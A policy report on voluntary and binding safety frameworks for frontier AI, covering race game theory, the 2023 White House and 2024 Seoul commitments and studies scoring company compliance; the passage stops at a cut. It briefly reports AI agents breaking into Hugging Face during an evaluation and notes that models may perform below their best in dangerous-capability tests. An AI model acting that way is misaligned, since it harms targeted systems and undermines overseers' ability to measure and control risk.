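# Shared safety frameworks for AGI: what they would need to contain, who would have to take part, and how voluntary and binding rules have performed

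## Why one company's precautions are not enough

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work, though definitions differ. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines AGI as a system that performs at least as well as humans on "all or almost all cognitive tasks" and calls it hypothetical. The companies closest to building AGI are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

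Since 2023 several frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which state the severe risks the company tests for, the capability thresholds at which it acts, and what it then does. A capability threshold is a stated degree of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as limiting who may use it, monitoring what they do with it, or protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). Some of the risk arises before any customer sees the product. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were running in one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Companies also use models internally, before or without releasing them, and Bengio and colleagues note that this internal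 deployment often involves systems more capable than the public ones.

A company can take all of these precautions alone, but its rivals may not. If they don't, the company loses money and competitive position by being careful.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe how this happens in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In most industries, customers, courts and regulators push companies to make safe products. These pressures are weaker in AI, because customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs too. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom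 on safety in the same way. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have already raised the minimum level of safety.

Their argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They concede that AI may not offer that advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If the advantage is small, companies have little temptation to cut back on precautions.

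### When skipping the tests always pays

Two companies, A and B, are each about to release a model. Each can test its model fully or skip the tests. The numbers below are made up for illustration and represent whatever the companies value, which is mostly profit. A's result comes first in each pair.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A skips** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

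If B tests, A gets 6 by testing and 8 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 2 by testing and 3 by skipping. So A does better by skipping, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both skip and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Trust does not remove the incentive to skip testing. A gains more from skipping when it is certain that B will test (2 points) than when B skips too (1 point). This is true even if both companies sincerely prefer that everyone tests and say so in public.

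A penalty changes these payoffs. Suppose an authority has probability *q* of catching a company that skips testing and fines it *F*, so that skipping costs *qF* on average. If the rival tests, skipping now brings 8 − *qF*, which is less than the 6 from testing once *qF* exceeds 2. If the rival skips, skipping brings 3 − *qF*, which is less than the 2 from testing once *qF* exceeds 1. Testing is therefore the better choice in every case when *qF* exceeds 2, which requires a fine above 20 if the chance of detection is 10%, or above 4 if it is 50%. With an average penalty of 1.5, the likely result is that one company tests and the other skips, because A's best reply is to skip if B tests (6.5 against 6) and to test if B skips (2 against 1.5).

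A fine of 20 is two and a half times the most that either company can earn in this example, and a bigger fine can make up for poor detection only as long as the company can pay it. Askell and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that a company whose losses stop at its ability to pay will give too little weight to the worst disasters. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a penalty that comes from the market instead. With some probability the public finds out that a developer ignored safety, nobody adopts its product, and it earns nothing. If that rule is applied to the table above, the chance of exposure must be more than one in three before testing is always the better choice.

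### When each company would test if the other did

Now suppose that a disaster at either company would ruin the market for both, so that a lone skipper gains less.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 8, 8 | 2, 7 |
| **A skips** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B tests, A prefers to test (8 against 7). If B skips, A prefers to skip (3 against 2). There are two stable outcomes, a good one in which both companies test and a bad one in which both skip, because in either case neither company gains by changing its choice on its own. This is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they work together but only hares if they hunt alone.

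What matters here is what A expects of B. Askell and colleagues give the general condition: a company should cooperate if doing so has the higher expected value, given the probability *p* that it assigns to the other cooperating. With these numbers A should test if

8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*),

which holds when *p* is greater than one half. (The same sum for the prisoner's dilemma has no solution: no degree of confidence is enough.) An inspector whom both companies believe, and who reports in time, can lift *p* from a coin toss to near certainty, and testing then follows from self-interest without any fine. A modest fine still makes the inspector's job easier. An average penalty of half a point cuts the confidence that A needs from 50% to 25%.

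Verification alone fails in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because A would skip testing even if it knew that B had tested. Verification helps more when companies interact repeatedly, since they can reward restraint and punish cheating, but only the cheating they can see. Askell and colleagues observe that such rewards and punishments can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt.

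### Which game the AI race resembles

Much of this argument concerns states racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) write in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the prevailing view is pessimistic. On this view, each state does best to race whatever its rival does, even if both know where racing could lead. They cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that a moratorium by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage.

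They place Katzke and Futerman (2025) on the other side. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a trust dilemma, which has the structure of the stag hunt. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument, but argue that it is a reason not to race. A rival that expected such an advantage would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, and losing control of a system able to overwhelm every army would be catastrophic. States that understood this would prefer mutual restraint, provided they could trust each other to keep to it.

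Roussel and colleagues think the answer depends on how bad losing control would be relative to the benefit of winning safely. When states judge this ratio to be low, they race. At higher values, each wants to pause if the other will, and at still higher values, each pauses regardless. In an uneven case, the leader pauses but the laggard does not, because it sees a chance to win. They acknowledge that the room for a pause currently looks limited. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

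For companies the closest analysis is by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two profit-maximising firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (pause) and 1 (race). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, somewhere in between. Once the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh boil the danger of racing down to a single "effective hazard" and find two cut-offs:

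- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra growth that both firms get by racing together, no equilibrium of the kind they mainly study has the two firms pacing themselves for good from a level start.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, and pacing still is.

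The middle band is effectively a stag hunt, in which both firms do better if both slow down, but a firm that slows down alone does slightly worse than if it had kept racing. In one of their examples the hazard is 0.9, between the cut-offs of 0.5 and 1. By their formulas, two level firms that keep pace with safety each earn 0.40 per unit of initial profit, and two that race each earn about 0.345. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340.

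*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows more clearly how much danger it takes to create a dilemma. In each round of its game, unsafe play earns more whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones. Only the accumulated risk reverses this. Over the whole race, two players who always play safe expect 59 points each, while two who always play unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. The pair therefore scores higher by playing safe once the risk passes about 13%. Below that, the players have no shared interest in restraint, although people outside the game may well have one.

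Most of these payoffs leave out the effects on people outside the companies. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms' payoffs also included society's losses. Even companies that accept the model's assumptions about the danger might settle for more risk than the public would.

Both games may also be going on at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that frames AI safety risks as classic games, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom that has the single bad outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, but they call it an open question whether AI development will turn into such a problem and how bad it would be. Nobody has measured the payoffs. It is more cautious to plan for the prisoner's dilemma, the harder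 game, because an arrangement with both inspection and penalties works in either game, while inspection alone may work only in the stag hunt.

Inspection also has to cover models before they are released. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm builds a capability and when its rival can observe it in a deployed product. At intermediate risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With a longer delay, a firm can build up a lead in private before anyone responds, and the lead is worth the race that follows. A check that begins at public release would therefore come too late to reassure a competitor, however thorough it was.

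### From private pledge to statute

The available instruments differ widely in how much inspection and punishment they provide. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make or keep. The published safety frameworks began this way. The company writes the text, judges its own compliance and can revise the text, so the penalty for a breach is some lost reputation and perhaps some lost customers. A code of practice applies one text to several companies. An audited standard adds an independent auditor, which checks each company against a fixed list of requirements, whereas an evaluator investigates without one. Some industries have gone further and set up a self-regulatory organisation, which writes rules for its members and enforces them, with or without government supervision.

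Under co-regulation, the law sets the duty and companies or other parties help write the detailed rules. The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI work roughly this way. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the Act's duties even if they don't. A statute can also set out the details itself. Both approaches create binding rules, which are duties that a public authority or court can enforce. One example is California's SB 53, which requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents.

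These categories overlap in practice. In the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Robert de Neufville summarises a review he wrote with Seth Baum, which sorts the proposed solutions to AI's collective action problems into government regulation, private markets and community self-organisation. A code backed by law combines two of these. The most binding instrument is also not always the best. Askell and colleagues warn that badly designed regulation can discourage innovation and even increase risk, and that AI companies can move to another country fairly easily. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would mostly protect the companies that already lead.

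A binding rule can also be weak. Suppose a statute is added to the prisoner's dilemma above, and its regulator catches one breach in twenty and fines the company 10 points. The average penalty is half a point, so both companies still skip precautions. In the stag hunt, a voluntary scheme whose inspectors everyone trusts would do more good than that. Comparing such arrangements means asking the same questions of each, whether it is labeled binding or voluntary: what the parties promised, who wrote the text, who checks compliance, what the penalty for a breach is, and what happened in practice.

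Most of these questions relate to the two games. If a promise is vague, rivals cannot tell whether it has been broken, so they do not know when to respond. Whoever drafts a text can write it to suit themselves. The chance of detection depends largely on who checks, and the penalty for a breach is the *F* in the sum.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a similar method, applying the same six questions to six arrangements for governing AI. He judges accountability by whether an overseer can observe conduct, demand a justification and impose consequences, a test borrowed from the political scientist Mark Bovens. The American regulator of medical devices gets the top rating because it reviews products before sale and can withdraw them afterwards. The software that some American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending does much worse, because trade secrecy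 hides its workings and no standing forum makes its developer answer for errors. The ratings are Rost's judgement alone, and he says that six cases cannot establish causes.

Of the five questions, "what happened?" is the hardest to answer about AI developers, because the companies hold most of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks, and no standardised external audits.

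## The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) describes these as the first major commitments that top AI companies made to governments.

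The July text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In it, the companies promise to:

1. test major new models by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, using both their own staff and outside experts
2. share information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards
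3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks
6. publish reports on what significant new models can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

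Parts of the commitments are fairly specific. The first lists five areas for red-teaming, including whether a model can copy itself. Other parts, such as the promise of "protecting children" in the seventh, are so broad that almost any company could claim to meet them. None of the eight sets a capability threshold or requires a company to stop. The promises to red-team and to publish reports apply to public releases, so a company could use a powerful model internally without doing either.

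The July commitments were also narrow in scope. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which at the time meant models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model as capable as GPT-4 without having to red-team it. In September, the second group of companies signed a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which covers any model more powerful than the company's own best. The change matters for companies that trail the leaders, because under the July wording they could release one improved model after another without ever passing the industry frontier.

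The revision also loosened the text. Companies now had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Their red-teaming and information sharing had to be consistent with their contracts as well as the law, so a customer contract could limit what a company shared about a risk.

Neither version appoints anyone to check compliance or sets a penalty for a breach, so in the two-company example the fine *F* is zero and a company that breaks its commitments risks only its reputation. In July the administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls them a "bridge to government action".

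### How the companies scored

To find out what the companies had done, Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording and scored 16 companies on each, giving 480 scores. They searched for documents the companies had published, both by hand and with the AI search service Perplexity, and counted what they found up to 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company scored yes on an indicator if they found a document showing that it met the indicator, and no otherwise.

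Two of the four researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Slightly more than half of the final scores are "yes", so two people guessing in that proportion would agree about half the time. The researchers did clearly better than that, but the scores still depend a lot on judgement. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

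Take the indicator on insider threats. In the third commitment, companies promise a "robust insider threat detection program", consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues turned this into a simpler condition, which is that the company has such a programme for its models or AI services. The evidence they found led to these scores:

- Anthropic got a yes, because its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, refers to an insider risk programme.
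- OpenAI got a no, because they found no evidence of one.
- Meta got a no, because it had stated an intention but had not shown that it acted on it.
- IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce got a no, because they offer related security services to customers but do not clearly say that they protect their own models this way.
- Palantir got a yes by default, on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models.

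The other nine companies also received a no, so only Anthropic earned the point with evidence. Anthropic's yes does not establish that its programme is robust, because the condition omits the word "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets.

Across all 30 indicators, OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The mean was 53% in the current version of the paper, while the abstracts of two other versions give 52% and 54%. The results vary much more by commitment:

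| Commitment | Indicators | Mean score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| 3. Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |
| 4. Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| 5. Watermarks and similar tools | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| 6. Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
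| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |

The two figures for model weights come from an inconsistency in the paper. The abstract gives a mean of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, and the introduction lists Palantir among them. The detailed tables give Palantir all three points by default, which raises the mean to 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero. The lower figure is more informative because Palantir showed no evidence of protecting any weights.

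Companies got even more points by default for watermarking. Eight got full marks because their main models do not produce audio or images, and Amazon got one of its points because its model does not produce audio. Together with Palantir's three points, these make up 36 of the 256 points awarded in the detailed tables. Excluding them from both the points earned and the points available lowers the overall score from 53% to about 50%.

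All 16 companies also got a point for belonging to a forum on safety standards, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Each had signed an agreement giving the institute access to its models before and after release. These agreements were the closest thing to an outside check that the researchers found, and the White House text did not require them.

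### Disclosure and conduct

Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they disclosed, and a company may keep a promise without publishing anything about it. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but it got no points for red-teaming because it did not show how it organised the exercises or which risks they covered. Companies also have a reason to withhold security details, which could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that each indicator on model weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more.

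A positive score can also mislead. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though it also encrypts messages end to end, which makes it impossible to detect when someone uses its platforms to sexually exploit a child. The researchers knew this but credited the positive step to keep their scoring consistent. Published documents may also leave out how well a company did the work. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, but they assessed a later model, o1, and relied on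 the company's own account.

For most of the commitments, a missing document is not a broken promise, because the companies never promised to publish one. Wang and colleagues treat the sixth commitment, on public reporting, as the only exception. But the first commitment also includes a promise to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures, so a score of zero on it is closer to a breach than a zero on model weights.

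Even the public reporting scores need careful reading. Only five of the 16 companies got the point for reporting safety evaluations. Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published some safety results but did not get the point because the results did not cover severe dangers such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The commitment mentions dangerous capabilities, but only to the extent that it is responsible to disclose them, so a more lenient scorer could have given all four companies the point.

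The clearest gap is in testing for self-replication, which the White House text names. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta confirmed it did not test for this specifically, but said it assessed autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. Wang and colleagues later found no evidence of such tests at either company. Both companies had signed the July text, however, so they could still argue that the promise did not apply to models no better than the best already on the market.

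The commitment on bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to outsiders who report flaws, can be interpreted loosely. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point because it had expanded its programme to include them. Stein-Perlman also thought a bounty that leaves out many model problems "arguably complies with the commitment".

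We also cannot infer from the scores what the companies would have done without the pledge. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Signing earlier may have given the first group more time to act, but Wang and colleagues think it more likely that their business practices already fitted the commitments better. Six of the first seven belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and had the highest scores of all the signatories. The automated search covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so it could include work that began before the company signed. The study did not compare the companies' conduct with their own earlier conduct or with that of similar companies that never signed, so it cannot isolate the effect of the pledge.

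### What companies told people who asked

On the first anniversary, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for MIT Technology Review, asked the original seven companies what they had done to meet the commitments. All but Inflection replied. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* reports welcome progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but little clarity about what the commitments themselves had changed.

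In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories to ask what they had done about each numbered commitment. Amazon (2025), Google and Inflection were among those that replied, and they differed a lot in how much they revealed. Amazon sent a general statement that covered red-teaming and watermarks in some detail. On security, Amazon described how customers can protect their data but did not mention protecting its own model weights. Google responded to all eight commitments. On the third, it said it keeps its models on its own infrastructure, where it can apply its security framework, but did not mention insider threats, which are part of that commitment.

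Inflection was more forthcoming. It wrote that it encrypts its model weights and lets only authorised staff with extra background checks handle them. Wang and colleagues had given it zero on model weights because they found no public document describing these measures, and their cut-off fell two weeks before Inflection replied. If Inflection's claim is true, the zero reflects poor disclosure rather than poor security. Inflection also admitted that, eighteen months after signing, it was still "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models and had no formal watermarking system. Wang and colleagues had given it full marks on watermarks because its main model produces neither audio nor images.

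These replies are still the companies' own accounts. The Brennan Center's February 2025 brief, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, covered a different pledge, in which 27 companies promised to counter deceptive AI content in elections. *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the center's researchers accepted written claims as truthful when rating the answers about that pledge and did not verify them independently. Asking companies directly can turn up information they have not published, but it doesn't test whether that information is correct.

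Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, targeted and publicly verifiable. Each commitment should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. It should apply to particular companies or roles in the industry, because it makes little sense to ask a company that hardly develops models to protect model weights better. As an example of targeting, they cite the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties. The public could verify commitments through, for instance, a report six months after signing that lists what the company did about each promise. Anthropic already has a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions.

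The last recommendation would do the most to fix the problems with the 2023 text, because anyone could see that a company had broken its commitment if it published no report. Checking whether a report was accurate would still require someone outside the company to have access to the evidence behind it.

### Whether the commitments still stand

The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that the commitments "were not undone". They were promises by the companies, so a new president could not repeal them. OpenAI, for example, had reproduced the full July text on its website, in *Moving AI governance forward*. The September 2023 announcement is now in an online archive of the Biden White House, where it is labeled historical material.

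The companies intend the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The text does not specify whether a state or foreign law would count. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 cover some of the same issues, so a company could argue that its promises have already lapsed, and nobody has authority under the commitments to decide whether they have.

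The companies have done little to clear this up. Shortly before Trump returned to office, FedScoop found that only a handful would comment publicly on whether they were sticking to the commitments. Eight days after the inauguration, Amazon told the Brennan Center that it continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments". A company that has since abandoned one of the eight commitments has no obligation to tell anyone.

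## The Seoul commitments and the companies' safety frameworks

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced another set of voluntary promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to them. Nine had already signed the White House commitments, and the newcomers included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China.

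The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. One sentence repeats all eight White House commitments in shortened form. The rest adds something those commitments lacked, which is a limit on the risk a company may take. The companies promise to:

- publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next AI summit, in France in February 2025
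- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them
- assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot
- tell the public how they are carrying this out, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

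Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that may include its home government, and assesses whether its models have crossed them. Under the commitments, it should be possible to tell whether a threshold has been crossed, which ought to rule out very vague wording. A company that changes its approach has to publish its reasons. But nobody is assigned to check any of this, and there is no penalty for a breach. Companies must explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess their compliance, so a company can satisfy that clause by saying that none do.

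The commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company that trails the leaders could argue that it has no such model to assess, as it could under the July 2023 White House text. The promise to publish a framework has no explicit exception of this kind and had a deadline, so it is the easiest part to check.

### Who published a framework

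Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) signed later, bringing the total to 20. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more organisations joined the official list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of published frameworks. The table compares METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as it stood in about March 2025 with what METR listed in December 2025. Asterisks mark the four later signatories.

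| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Finished framework by about March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic*, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft by about March, final version later in 2025 | xAI |
| Nothing by about March, framework later in 2025 | Nvidia* |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI*, Inflection, MiniMax*, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

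At most ten of the 20 companies therefore met the deadline with a finished framework. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that failed to publish, which must include IBM and Samsung. All three Chinese signatories are among the eight.

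Little changed in 2026. The March 2026 version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the same six companies as having no framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had none.

The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to act. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025. METR's early list already had 11, including xAI's draft. If both counts cover the same 12 companies, at least six frameworks appeared in roughly the first three months of 2025, on either side of the deadline. Anthropic is a clear exception, since it published its first policy in September 2023, eight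 months before Seoul. The scores for the White House commitments provide no comparable evidence that a pledge changed what companies did.

### Disputes over what counts

METR's list shows whether a company has published a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, asked whether each of the 16 original signatories had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Nine days after the deadline, it concluded that ten had not, including Mistral, which had no published framework, and Meta, despite the framework it had published. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

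xAI is the most awkward case. It published a draft in February 2025, released its Grok 4 model in July and finished the framework in August. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed in its framework to share such results. They also report that Grok 4's scores on cyber tests exceeded thresholds in the draft, and that xAI removed those thresholds from the final version. xAI could argue that a draft did not yet bind it. In that case, though, it had released a major model five months after the deadline with no framework in force.

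Even the claim about the thresholds depends on how one reads xAI's final text. METR still counts xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, and quotes a passage about quantitative thresholds that xAI "may utilize". Because xAI can choose whether to use these thresholds, its rivals have little to rely on.

### What the frameworks share

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) records which of the 12 published frameworks contain each of nine elements. METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, so it has a stake in their success.

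| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing at |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 | – |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
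| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 | – |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | – |

Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all nine. They are also the only companies with conditions for halting both development and deployment, which the Seoul text covers together. Several of them have since weakened those conditions. A missing capability threshold is less clearly a breach, because the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on risk estimates or other factors.

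Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. They differ more on risks from AI that acts or does research by itself. As of December 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and OpenAI covered the automation of AI research, and Naver and xAI covered loss of control. Cohere, G42, Meta and Nvidia covered neither, though Meta has since added provisions on loss of control.

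### One threshold from test to response

OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, set out in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, shows how a framework is supposed to work. Both METR and Stelling and colleagues examined that version.

A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and "counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, the threshold does not rise as competitors release more helpful chatbots.

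OpenAI then has to test what the model can do. Its testers try to bring out the model's full abilities, since a model that refuses questions or performs below its best would look safer than it is. According to METR, the usual methods across the industry include questions designed with biologists, comparisons of the model's answers with experts' answers, and trials of how much access to a model helps novices. In an early case, OpenAI judged that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

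Staff put the results in a report for the company's Safety Advisory Group, which assesses whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, OpenAI must protect the model during development and add safeguards before release. These are meant to resist attempts to trick the model into helping, detect misuse, and limit sensitive abilities to vetted users. A second report describes the safeguards, and the group recommends what to do next. At the higher "Critical" level, a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make one without human intervention. OpenAI then needs safeguards even if it has no plans to release the model, and it commits to halting further development until they are in place.

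OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. It can accept the remaining risk and act without the Safety Advisory Group, although the company's board can reverse the decision. Much also depends on how OpenAI interprets its own terms, because the framework sets no numerical threshold for "meaningful" assistance and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Competitors also cannot easily compare OpenAI's threshold with their own. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic set its first threshold at significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds both to make or obtain such a weapon and to deploy it. A model that helped novices make a weapon but not deploy it could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's.

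Some companies also reserve the right to consider what their competitors do. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic can judge their safeguards relative to those of other developers, and that Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends such flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. In the stag hunt, it makes sense for a company's safeguards to depend on what its rival does. But these clauses set no minimum, so a company can justify weakening its safeguards by pointing to a competitor that has already done so.

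### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

METR's counts show which elements are present but not how strong they are. In a study at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure strength. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each of the 12 frameworks on all of them. A bare mention scores 10%, a decent account with important gaps 50%, and an exemplary account 100%. A company that writes "may consider" scores lower than one that writes "will". Two researchers split the criteria between them for the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores.

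Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an Emirati company, with 24%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The last column below is for a hypothetical company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best company | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
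| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

Since the hypothetical company would score nearly three times the median, the researchers think much stronger frameworks are feasible now. They may even be underestimating how much stronger. The last column gives the hypothetical company 28% for analysing risks, which is what OpenAI scores by itself, but other companies beat OpenAI on several of the criteria in that area. On describing the security that a dangerous model needs, for example, G42 scores 90% and OpenAI 10%. A company that combined the best of all 12 frameworks should therefore score above 28%, so that figure and the overall 51% are probably too low. This also weakens the researchers' suggestion that the low ceiling for risk analysis may mean good methods do not exist yet.

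The frameworks were especially weak in these areas:

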